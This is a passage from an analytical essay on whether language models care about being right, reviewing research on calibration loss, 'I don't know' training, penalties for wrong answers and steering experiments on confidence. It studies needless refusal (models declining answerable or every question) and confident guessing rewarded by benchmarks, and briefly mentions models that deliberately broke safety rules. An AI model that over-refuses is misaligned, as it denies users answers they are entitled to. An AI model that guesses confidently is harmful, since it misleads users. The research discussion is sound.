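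Huang and colleagues report the best evidence of real loss. They measured how much a model's repeated answers to a question differed in meaning. This signal had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in tuned models, hardly better than chance. When they repeated the questions that tuned models had confidently answered wrong, 68.4% of the errors were rigid, meaning the model gave the same false answer again.

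Token probabilities still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones in the same tuned models, even though agreement among repeated answers no longer did. According to Huang and colleagues' counts, answers with a probability of at least 95% were right between 74% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 22% to 34% for the rest. Sorting the answers into these two groups gives an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.77.

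Reweighting may explain part of this difference. If a model gives an answer 99% of its probability, ten attempts will all agree about 90% of the time. At 99.99%, they will nearly always agree. Repeated sampling therefore barely distinguishes the two cases, even though the token probabilities differ.

Huang and colleagues also examined which token each layer of Mistral-7B ranked highest. A wrong answer's lead over its rivals stayed near zero until roughly the last 15% of the layers, then grew sharply. Confident correct answers developed in much the same way, so the lack of a clear favourite in the earlier layers did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones, and it does not show that those layers preserve uncertainty about the errors.

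Another test is to ask a tuned model how sure it is. If its stated confidence is well calibrated when its token probabilities are not, some of the information must have survived. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Tian and colleagues reported this pattern in 2023 for models trained with RLHF. Ma and colleagues did not find it in Qwen3-8B. Before they trained the model, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.609, well below the figure for its token probabilities, and after training it fell to 0.532. Asking a model for its confidence is therefore an unreliable fix for poor calibration, but when it fails, that does not prove the information is gone, because the model may be bad at putting it into words.

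Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a different change to the prompt, presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. This reduced the calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how they asked for confidence. But three quarters of the answers in this test were wrong, so lowering a model's confidence in every answer would also have improved its calibration. The researchers saw no clear difference in how the models' confidence behaved for right and wrong answers. Their result shows that some of the overconfidence depends on the conversational format, but not that models can tell which answers deserve less confidence.

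Retraining improves calibration the most, but it is the weakest evidence that a model's original calibration survived preference training. *Know When You're Wrong* reports that tuned Qwen3 models reached an average calibration error of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879 after further supervised training, partly on correct solutions they had generated themselves. Reinforcement learning and DPO gave AUROCs of 0.809 and 0.785. Ma and colleagues rewarded their model separately for its answer and for stating its confidence accurately. The error in its stated confidence was 0.128, compared with 0.372 after ordinary training, with no loss of accuracy. In both cases the model learned from graded answers, so it may have acquired a new estimate of whether it is right instead of recovering an old one.

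Ma and colleagues think that training on verifiable rewards distorts the model's internal representation, because a small classifier they trained on statistics from the model's output predicted correctness poorly afterwards, with an average AUROC of 0.575. But the model's unadjusted token probabilities scored 0.749 after the same training, so the classifier had failed to use a signal that was still there.

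For token probabilities at least, the evidence mostly suggests that preference training distorts the scale of a model's confidence rather than destroying its knowledge of which answers are likely to be right. Some of that knowledge is probably lost too, since AUROC fell slightly in Ma and colleagues' experiment and the agreement signal nearly vanished in Huang and colleagues'.

### From lost calibration to lack of concern

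The argument from lost calibration is that a model that cared about being right would have stayed calibrated, so the decline in calibration once developers reward something else shows that the model never cared.

This conflicts with the usual explanation of why base models are calibrated. If fitting text produces calibration whether or not a model cares about being right, then a base model's calibration is no evidence that it cares. But if models that care and models that don't are equally likely to be calibrated, they are also equally likely to be miscalibrated. A critic who dismisses calibration as a by-product therefore can't treat its loss, by itself, as evidence that a model doesn't care.

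Losing calibration under the pressure of training doesn't establish the lack of persistence that the critic might see in it. Persistence concerns what a subject does with its estimate, and training can change the estimate itself. A drug that made a surgeon feel certain of every diagnosis would ruin her calibration, but she might care as much as before about getting diagnoses right, and she might order more tests if she knew about the drug. To learn whether she still cared, we would have to look at her actions, which calibration scores don't measure.

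Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make it overconfident, so overconfidence isn't a reliable sign that developers trained a model for approval. Ma and colleagues used such a reward, and their model became both more accurate and more overconfident. If miscalibration showed indifference to truth, this reward would have made the model more indifferent, which seems implausible.

A better argument for the critic starts from what training selected for and does not treat calibration as evidence of concern. Developers use preference training to turn a text predictor into something that answers people, and they could also have used it to reward the model for judging its own reliability accurately. Proper scoring rules have existed since 1950, and Ma and colleagues' results suggest that such a reward need not reduce accuracy. Instead, developers have mostly rewarded answers that people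 like or that pass a check, and most benchmarks give no credit for admitting doubt. Even if the ranking of answers survived preference training, that was because nothing removed it. On this view, the charge that a model's design aims at something other than truth is strongest for preference training, because that stage shapes how the model talks to users.

This is a serious argument, but its conclusion is about what developers rewarded, and a model can acquire dispositions that nobody rewarded, as base models did when they became calibrated. The argument is also weaker against training on verifiable rewards, which does reward right answers, though not knowing which answers are right. It would no longer apply if developers rewarded accurate confidence, but the model would then be like the forecaster paid for accuracy, and we would still have to ask what it would do if the reward changed.

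## Training a model to say it does not know

Since 2023, several research groups have trained models to say "I don't know" when they would otherwise guess wrong, or to state how sure they are. Such training could make the second premise of the argument true, because a model's confidence would then control what it says. Whether it would also support the third premise depends on what a model learns when it learns to decline to answer.

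### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The most direct method is to write examples of declining to answer and train a model to predict them, like any other text. Choosing the questions is harder, because one model may be able to answer a question that another cannot. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) chose questions that each model had answered incorrectly.

1. The model answers every question in a training set once.
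2. The researchers sort the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
3. They write out each question with the correct answer, and add "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
4. They train the model to predict the answer and the phrase that follows it.

After this training, the model answers a new question and then completes the sentence "I am" with "sure" or "unsure". Every answer in the training examples is correct, so the model can learn from them only which questions and facts tend to go with "unsure", and can't learn to be unsure of false answers.

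Zhang and colleagues tested three models from the LLaMA family on two sets of questions, training on half of the subjects in each set and holding back the rest. They ranked each model's answers from most to least confident and used a score called average precision to measure how near the top the right ones came. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored higher than an ordinarily fine-tuned copy, both on the subjects in its training (94.4 against 94.0 on one set and 68.9 against 51.9 on the other) and on those held back (77.3 against 64.1 and 77.4 against 67.4). The two smaller models did worse than their ordinary copies in two of four tests on new subjects. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so a better match between confidence and correctness may not account for all of these gains.

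In another version, the researchers sorted the questions by how much ten of the model's answers to each one disagreed, and this did better in eight of twelve comparisons. Training this way teaches a model to put one of its confidence signals into words.

The same models were also tested on unanswerable questions, which contradicted common sense or asked about made-up concepts. They declined between 87% and 99% of these, while models with ordinary fine-tuning declined between 1% and 35%, even though their prompt allowed it. These rates alone don't show whether a model declines selectively, because a model that declined every question would score 100%.

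Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, proposed two scores that together detect needless refusals. Both compare a model before and after training. Prudence looks at the questions that the model did not answer correctly either before or after, and gives the share that it now declines. Over-conservativeness is the share it now declines of the questions it used to get right. The overall score is

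honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

A model that declines everything scores 1 on both measures, and a model that never declines scores 0 on both. Both models therefore have an honesty score of 0.5, and a model that declines at random also scores 0.5 on average. Like AUROC, the score rises above 0.5 only if the model declines the right questions.

Yang and colleagues also tried different ways of labelling the examples. In one, they drew several answers to each question, kept the correct ones, and replaced each wrong one with an apology for not knowing. If seven out of ten answers were right, the model trained on seven right answers and three apologies. A model that fitted these examples perfectly would decline that question three times in ten, as often as it used to get it wrong, without determining whether it knows the answer.

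Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They asked the chat model Llama-2-7b-chat a large set of trivia questions, each ten times, and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. After training, the model either answered correctly or appropriately declined up to 78.96% of the test questions. But under this standard, a question the model gets right nine times in ten counts as unknown, so declining it counts as a success even though the user loses an answer that was 90% likely to be right.

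Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" made it decline some questions it knew the answer to. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem with preference training, using pairs of responses in which a right answer was preferred to "I don't know" on known questions, and "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer on unknown ones. Preference training can therefore improve how a model uses its confidence, even though it often harms calibration when the preferences only reflect which answer people like better.

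### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

When researchers fine-tune a model on examples, they have to decide how sure it should be before it answers. A scoring scheme can set this threshold by penalizing wrong answers, but most benchmarks don't penalize them, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know", even when the question is about a birthday the model doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Three of the other nine use a language model to judge whether an answer is right, so a convincing wrong answer may occasionally earn credit too.

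Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for made-up answers would not change much as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing. They say that giving models a search engine would not change much either, because guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance when the search fails. They recommend changing how the main benchmarks score wrong answers.

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

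p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Answering is better than declining when this is above zero, which means when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 0, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. It should answer only when it is more than 50% sure with λ = 1, 75% sure with λ = 3, and 90% sure with λ = 9. Cheng and colleagues' standard is stricter still, since declining a question with a 90% chance of success raises the expected score only if a wrong answer loses more than nine points.

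Kalai and colleagues propose that a benchmark choose a confidence threshold t, set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), and state both in the instructions. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) Some human exams have worked this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. If the threshold is stated, one model can be the best at every threshold by answering when its confidence is high enough and abstaining otherwise. If it is not stated, which model scores best depends on the penalty, since harsher penalties favor more cautious models.

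Some scores that do take account of declined questions still encourage a good deal of guessing. Yona and colleagues mention F1, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it attempts. For a model with C right answers in A attempts at N questions, F1 is

2C / (N + A).

If an answer has probability p of being correct, attempting it adds 2p to the numerator of F1 on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises the score whenever p is more than half of the current F1. To maximize its score, a model with an F1 of 0.5 should therefore guess whenever it has a better than one in four chance of being correct.

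### Penalising wrong answers in training

Developers can use the same scoring as a reward. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) changed ordinary training on verifiable rewards so that a right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ. They trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, each with a different penalty λ. The task was to solve logic puzzles in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, by working out which characters are liars.

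With no penalty, the model almost never declined and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. These models declined 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, so their reluctance to answer depended on the puzzles' difficulty.

After about 80 steps of training, the copy with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it declined only 10% of them, while still declining nearly all of the hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was learning which puzzles to decline and had not lost its ability to solve puzzles.

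The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up declining every puzzle, which was not the best policy even by its own scoring. A model that always declines earns nothing, but the copy trained with a penalty of 10 still averaged 0.559 points per puzzle when scored with a penalty of 20. Needless refusal can therefore result from a failure of training, as well as from scoring that makes some needless refusals worth accepting to avoid wrong answers.

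The researchers repeated the experiment on difficult mathematics problems with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed about five wrong answers for every right answer lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for every additional wrong answer removed. This was still worthwhile under a penalty of 10, but a user who would rather see an occasional mistake than lose a third of the answers would disagree.

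Mohamadi and colleagues also took the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 and asked it again whenever it declined, up to 64 attempts in all. The share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and the share still declined fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so about four fifths of the abstentions turned into right answers. In these cases, the model probably declined because one attempt at the reasoning had failed to reach an answer worth giving, not because the puzzle was beyond it.

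### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that gives a confidence level, such as 70%, provides more information than one that only answers or declines, because users can apply their own thresholds. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason about a question, answer it, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and q (the Brier penalty).

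Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, honest reporting is the best policy for any given answer. The effect on the choice of answer is less obvious. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the penalty averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting this from the average reward for a right answer, which is p, leaves

p² − (q − p)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, a model that reports p scores p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model reports 60%, and 0.20 if it reports 100%.

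The reward for a right answer is essential. Without it, reporting 60% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right earns −0.24 on average, while giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. A model trained for calibration alone could score perfectly by giving absurd answers and disclaiming them. It would estimate its own accuracy very well and report it honestly, without trying to answer correctly.

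Damani and colleagues make this objection to earlier work that rewarded only calibration, including *Rewarding Doubt* (2025). That study trained models with a version of the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. However, the model stated its confidence after giving its answer, and the reward was for the confidence, so any incentive to answer badly would have been indirect.

The logarithmic score has a further problem if researchers put it in place of the Brier penalty in Damani and colleagues' reward. An honest report then earns

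p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is about −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance. A certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model would again do better by being wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics. The calibration error and AUROC in the table are computed from each model's stated confidence.

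| Training | Accuracy, familiar task | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, six new sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, minus the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty greatly improved the calibration of the model's stated confidence, with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty helped little, lowering its calibration error on the familiar task from 0.37 to 0.34.

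The gain in discrimination on the familiar task is less impressive than it looks, because the token probabilities of the model rewarded only for right answers already had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the new model's stated confidence. On that task, the new training largely taught the model to state a distinction between right and wrong answers that ordinary training had left in the token probabilities. The new model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 for always saying 62%. On the new sets, the ordinarily trained model's token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.60, so the new training may have added something more general.

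Other results suggest that this ability does not transfer well from every subject. After training on mathematics, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.60 on other subjects and a Brier score of 0.28, which is worse than always saying 50%. A version first trained on 500 written analyses of uncertainty had a Brier score of 0.24, but its accuracy on those subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

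Damani and colleagues also added up the model's confidence in rival answers to the same question. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. It stayed close to 100% on the familiar task but often exceeded it on new ones, where the model could be highly confident in two contradictory answers.

### How often current models decline

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether commercial models already decline at the right moments when told the penalty for a mistake. They gave school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions to 11 leading models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, all from 2025. In the prompts, they allowed the models to answer "I don't know", asked for the highest possible score, and set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer.

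With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, and their behaviour hardly changed as the penalty grew. At the highest penalty, a model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong would lose 9.1 points per question on average, while a model that declines every question would lose nothing. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

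According to Damani and colleagues, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) found that models also struggle to decline questions that have no answer, and that training them to reason often makes this worse. Most leading models declined few questions in the SimpleQA Verified results that Yona and colleagues plotted.

All these figures are for models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may decline more often, so the low rates are best read as describing how developers trained models at that time.

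There are two explanations for these rates. Yona and colleagues think that models cannot separate their errors from their right answers well enough, and that developers are unwilling to lose right answers by having models abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues think that models can tell them apart but have learned to always answer. Their mathematics results partly support this, because a small penalty in training removed nearly half the errors and lost only about one right answer in ninety. Yona and colleagues' explanation is more plausible for obscure facts, where nothing in the question shows whether the model has learned the answer.

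### The reward-seeker objection

If a system seeks only points, training it with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer will teach it to decline whenever its chance of being right is below 75%, because no other policy earns more. A system that cared about being right, and required at least a 75% chance before answering, would behave the same way. The objection is that learned abstention therefore can't be evidence of concern for truth, just as a quiz contestant's passes aren't evidence of it when wrong answers lose points.

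The objection fits how Mohamadi and colleagues interpret an "I don't know" from their models, as the result of training in which the expected penalty for a wrong answer outweighed the expected reward for a right one. A version of the objection also applies to fine-tuning on examples, even though it awards no points. A model can learn to answer certain questions with a stock apology without caring whether its answers to them would have been true.

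Defenders of the argument from abstention can reply that people also learn scruples from praise and blame. A junior doctor might start checking drug doses because a senior colleague humiliated her for guessing one. Years later, she may still check them on a night shift when nobody would find out if she didn't. She first learned to check because she was embarrassed, but we would not conclude from this that she doesn't care about getting the dose right. Another doctor might have learned from the same humiliation only to avoid guessing in front of senior colleagues. Knowing how the two doctors learned doesn't tell us which of them cares about getting the dose right.

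The comparison with people is imperfect. The first doctor probably already cared about her patients and understood why a wrong dose was dangerous, so the blame led her to form a new habit out of a concern she already had. Nobody knows whether a language model has anything comparable before it is penalized. The doctor's colleague also gave her a reason, whereas reinforcement learning only makes higher-scoring responses more likely.

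These differences make it less probable that a penalty would produce concern for truth, but they don't rule it out. Reinforcement learning acts on a model's responses, so any aim that leads to the same responses will earn the same points. For the same reason, the reply removes an argument against concern but gives no reason to think that a model which declines at the right moments cares about being right. For evidence of that, we would have to look at situations unlike the training, where different aims would lead to different answers.

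### What a model might have learned

At least three different lessons would explain why a model declines the right questions in training.

| What the model may have learned | On new topics | When the penalty changes |
|---|---|---|
| A response to surface cues of obscurity | Declines whatever sounds obscure, even if it knows the answer, and answers familiar-sounding questions that it gets wrong | Declines as often as before |
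| A payoff rule | Declines when its estimated chance of being right is below the threshold | Declines more when errors cost more, and never when they cost nothing |
| A general aim at accuracy | Declines when it is likely to be wrong, even if nothing suggests a test | Declines more when errors cost more, but marks its guesses as guesses when they cost nothing |

Fine-tuning could teach a model to say "I am unsure" largely in response to surface cues, such as unusual wording or a difficult subject. Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of each training question, meaning how unexpected its text was to the model. For their largest model, perplexity averaged 81 on the exam questions it had got wrong and 22 on those it had got right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also gave more varied answers to the questions the largest model had got wrong, so many of them were probably difficult for models in general.

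A tendency to decline questions containing unfamiliar names would also explain the high refusal rates on made-up concepts, since invented names are the least familiar. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models behave in much the same way on concepts that don't exist as on rare ones that do. If models are responding to unfamiliar names, a model that has learned to decline questions about invented diseases may also decline questions about rare diseases that it knows something about. Researchers could test this by pairing obscure facts that a model knows with facts about famous people that it doesn't know. A model that relied on surface cues would tend to decline the questions it could answer.

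The experiments with changed penalties are evidence against a payoff rule, at least one that responds to the penalty stated in the prompt. The 11 commercial models barely responded to it, though nobody had trained them to. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a model to respond to it on mathematics problems, choosing a penalty between 0 and 10 at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but the rate increased by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the models they had trained separately on each penalty. A model trained on a single fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the other penalties, did slightly better overall.

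The model had apparently learned a roughly constant degree of caution that suited the average penalty. An ideal reward-seeker would instead have adjusted its caution to each problem's penalty and earned more points. But constant caution is no closer to concern for truth than caution adjusted to maximize reward. It resembles a habit applied regardless of the stakes.

Raising the penalty for wrong answers can't show whether a model follows a payoff rule or aims at accuracy, because it would decline more often in either case. Removing the penalty is more informative. Without a penalty, a model that follows a payoff rule has no reason to decline or to tell the user that it is guessing. A model that aims at accuracy might guess too, but outside a quiz we would expect it to say that it was guessing. Researchers who only count how often a model declines would miss this difference.

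The results on new topics give some support to the idea that models learn something more general than a response to surface cues. Damani and colleagues' model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones nearly as well on six unfamiliar sets of questions as on the task it was trained on. Mohamadi and colleagues report that the effects of a penalty also carried over from one set of medical exam questions to another, although the two sets are similar. But training on mathematics transferred only weakly to other subjects, and the smaller LLaMA models did worse than their ordinary versions.

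Poor transfer is hard to interpret, however, because a model may fail on a new topic for lack of information. Yona and colleagues describe work by Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to confess when they had deliberately broken safety rules. The models did not also learn to confess to making up facts. Yona and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't report an error it can't detect. A person who cared a great deal about the truth would also fail to correct a mistake she had no reason to suspect. The result could also mean that the models had learned a narrow habit instead of general honesty. To find out whether a model uses the information it does have, researchers need to change its confidence directly and see whether its decision to answer changes too.

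## Whether confidence governs what a model does

The second premise is that a model's confidence governs what it says. To test this, researchers have to measure the confidence separately from the decision to answer, and preferably also change the confidence.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did both in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They studied OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and two large open models, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. All four date from 2024 or 2025, and none is a reasoning model.

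### An experiment in four phases

The researchers turned 1,000 short factual questions into multiple-choice questions and put them to each model in several ways.

1. The model has to pick one of four options. The researchers record the probability that it gives to its choice, after adjusting the temperature to improve calibration. In a separate prompt, they ask how likely that answer is to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
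2. The same questions return with a fifth option, which lets the model decline.
3. The researchers raise or lower the confidence of one model, Gemma, by changing its internal numbers, and count how often it declines.
4. They tell each model to decline whenever its confidence is below a stated threshold, which they vary from 0% to 100%.

Another language model wrote the incorrect answer options. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". A model can rule out "Golden Gate" without any information about the award.

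The researchers measured confidence before the models had any way to decline, and this order matters. When they measured GPT-4o's confidence with a threshold already in the prompt, the instruction affected the measurement. The measured confidence almost perfectly predicted whether the model would answer or decline because it largely reflected that decision.

### When the models were free to decline

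GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions in the second phase. If c is its confidence from the first phase, on a scale from 0 to 1, the fitted probability that it declines is

1 / (1 + exp(4.871c − 2.746)).

By the equation above, GPT-4o declines to answer 58% of the time when it is 50% confident and 16% of the time when it is 90% confident. The equation puts the point where GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or decline at 56% confidence. The paper reports 77%, using a version of the statistical model that also includes difficulty. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but GPT-4o clearly declines less often as its confidence rises.

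Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with other possible explanations of GPT-4o's behaviour. They measured each question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled. They also measured how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and summarised the question's topic and wording in ten numbers. In a statistical model that included confidence and all these measures, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor. But the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the researchers' measure of topic and wording, so GPT-4o may also have responded to features of the questions that the numbers missed.

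Confidence also predicted when the other three models declined to answer. The table gives each model's results as a share of all the questions. The last column gives the expected share of correct answers if the model had declined the same number of questions at random.

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Right when it could decline | Wrong | Declined | Right if it declined at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
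| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 27.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 37.0% |

When GPT-4o declined some questions, its wrong answers fell from 363 to 134, but its right answers also fell from 637 to 300. It gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least about one and a half times as bad as a right answer is good. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Declining the same number at random would have left about 276 right answers and 158 wrong ones, so choosing which questions to decline gained it about 24 right answers.

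GPT-4o had a better signal than this suggests. Its token probabilities in the first phase had an AUROC of 0.746. (The paper's higher figure of 0.90 comes from a separate set of questions used to choose the temperature.) If the confidence scores of its right and wrong answers follow two overlapping bell curves with an AUROC of 0.746, then by answering only the 434 questions on which it was most confident, GPT-4o would have got about 355 of them right, or 82%. Its actual decisions achieved less than a third of that possible improvement over declining at random.

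Part of the loss may have come from changed answers, since GPT-4o's first choice remained its favourite among the four options only 82% of the time. But its decisions also depended on things only weakly related to whether it was right. The models' stated confidence on the ten-step scale helped predict when they declined, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. Yet GPT-4o's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.546. Relying more on such a signal makes declining less effective at avoiding errors.

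Gemma's activations suggest the same. Just before Gemma answered in the first phase, they contained information that predicted whether it would later decline the question, beyond what either confidence measure could predict (AUROC 0.77). The researchers could not identify this information. They tested whether it was a further sign that the answer was right, but such a sign predicted declining no better than chance (AUROC 0.51).

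### What the instructions did

The prompt in the second phase urged the models to be careful and told them that it was "better to be safe than sorry". It also warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, though every question had one. A model that took this warning seriously had good reason to decline more often. The fifth option was ambiguous, because a model could choose it to mean "I don't know" or "none of these is right". DeepSeek could answer two thirds of the questions but declined 82% of them, which may show trust in the instructions more than doubt about its own answers.

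Every question came with the same warning, so the warning doesn't explain why models declined more often when they were less confident. But because of the warning, we can infer little from their overall rates of declining about how they behave when nobody has urged caution.

The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of their analyses because it declined only 4% of the questions. That is reasonable for a study of how confidence affects declining, since 40 cases are few to fit a curve to, but the omission matters more for the second premise. A model that answers 96% of hard questions after such a warning makes little use of the option to decline, whatever its confidence. The finding that confidence predicts declining in every model analysed therefore applies only to models that declined often enough to be included.

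### Raising and lowering confidence

A model's confidence and how often it declines to answer could be correlated because they share a cause, such as the wording of a question. To rule this out, the researchers used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity.

They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. For each group, they averaged Gemma's internal activity just before it answered, then subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. Because every answer was correct, the difference should reflect confidence and not correctness. They then added this difference to Gemma's activity on 500 new questions to make it more confident, or subtracted it to make it less confident. The changes were small, at most 6% of the usual size of the activity.

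Gemma declined about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something inside Gemma related to its confidence helps cause it to decline.

It is less clear that the activity the researchers changed represents confidence in an answer. They sorted the questions by the probability of Gemma's best answer minus the probability it gave to declining. The "low confidence" questions therefore included some on which Gemma was already close to declining, and subtracting the difference in activity between high- and low-confidence questions may have pushed it directly towards declining. The researchers used activity from the second phase because steering usually works best in the context where the activity was recorded. A cleaner test would take the difference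 from the first phase, when Gemma could not decline and its activity could not have included a choice between answering and declining.

The same problem affects the estimate that 67% of the effect of steering passed through confidence. The researchers calculated this share with a mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect between possible routes. Their measure of the confidence route was

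change in the probability of the best answer − change in the probability of declining.

Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it declined exactly when the margin between the probability of its top answer and the probability of declining fell below zero. The measure is the change in that margin, so finding that most of the effect passes through it is close to finding that Gemma declined because declining had become its most probable response. The analysis attributed another 26% to a change in how readily Gemma declined at a given level of confidence, but this split depends on the same measure.

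Steering also changed how many questions Gemma answered much more than it changed how well it chose them. When steered most strongly towards low confidence, it answered a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right, compared with 53.7% when it answered nearly all of them. Someone with a good sense of which of their answers were shaky would give those up first if they became less confident about everything. Gemma did this only slightly, which fits how weakly its token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.63).

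### Setting the threshold by instruction

In the last phase, models were told to estimate privately how likely their answer was to be right. They were to answer if the estimate was above the threshold and otherwise choose the fifth option, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. This new meaning removes the ambiguity about questions with no correct answer.

GPT-4o declined more as the threshold rose and less as its confidence from the first phase rose, and the two effects were about equally strong. An ideal model would switch from answering to declining when the threshold passed its own confidence. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to do either was roughly

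1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. At 80% confidence this comes to 46%, so GPT-4o was as likely to ask for advice as to answer when the instructions clearly told it to answer. At about 54% confidence the formula gives zero. Taken literally, GPT-4o would then ask for advice half the time even if the prompt told it to answer whenever it had any confidence at all.

At 80% confidence, the equivalent figures were 53.5% for Gemma, 67.1% for Qwen and 75.7% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was close to the ideal on average, but its decisions varied widely. According to the fitted curve, DeepSeek would still answer about a third of the time if it was 80% confident and the prompt told it to answer only when certain.

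Higher thresholds should also make the remaining answers more accurate. For GPT-4o, each 10-point rise in the threshold improved accuracy by only about 1.1 points.

The prompt here gave the models a threshold, whereas the 11 commercial models that barely reacted to a stated penalty for wrong answers had to work one out themselves. That may be part of why the models here adjusted more. However, the prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can evidently tie its decision to its confidence under some instructions, but this disposition is fragile because it depends on finding the right paraphrase.

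### How familiarity controls refusal

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal mechanism that makes a chatbot say it doesn't know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a mood.

Researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four categories, one feature was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. For example, the feature for known names responded to "12 Angry Men", and the one for unknown names to "20 Angry Men".

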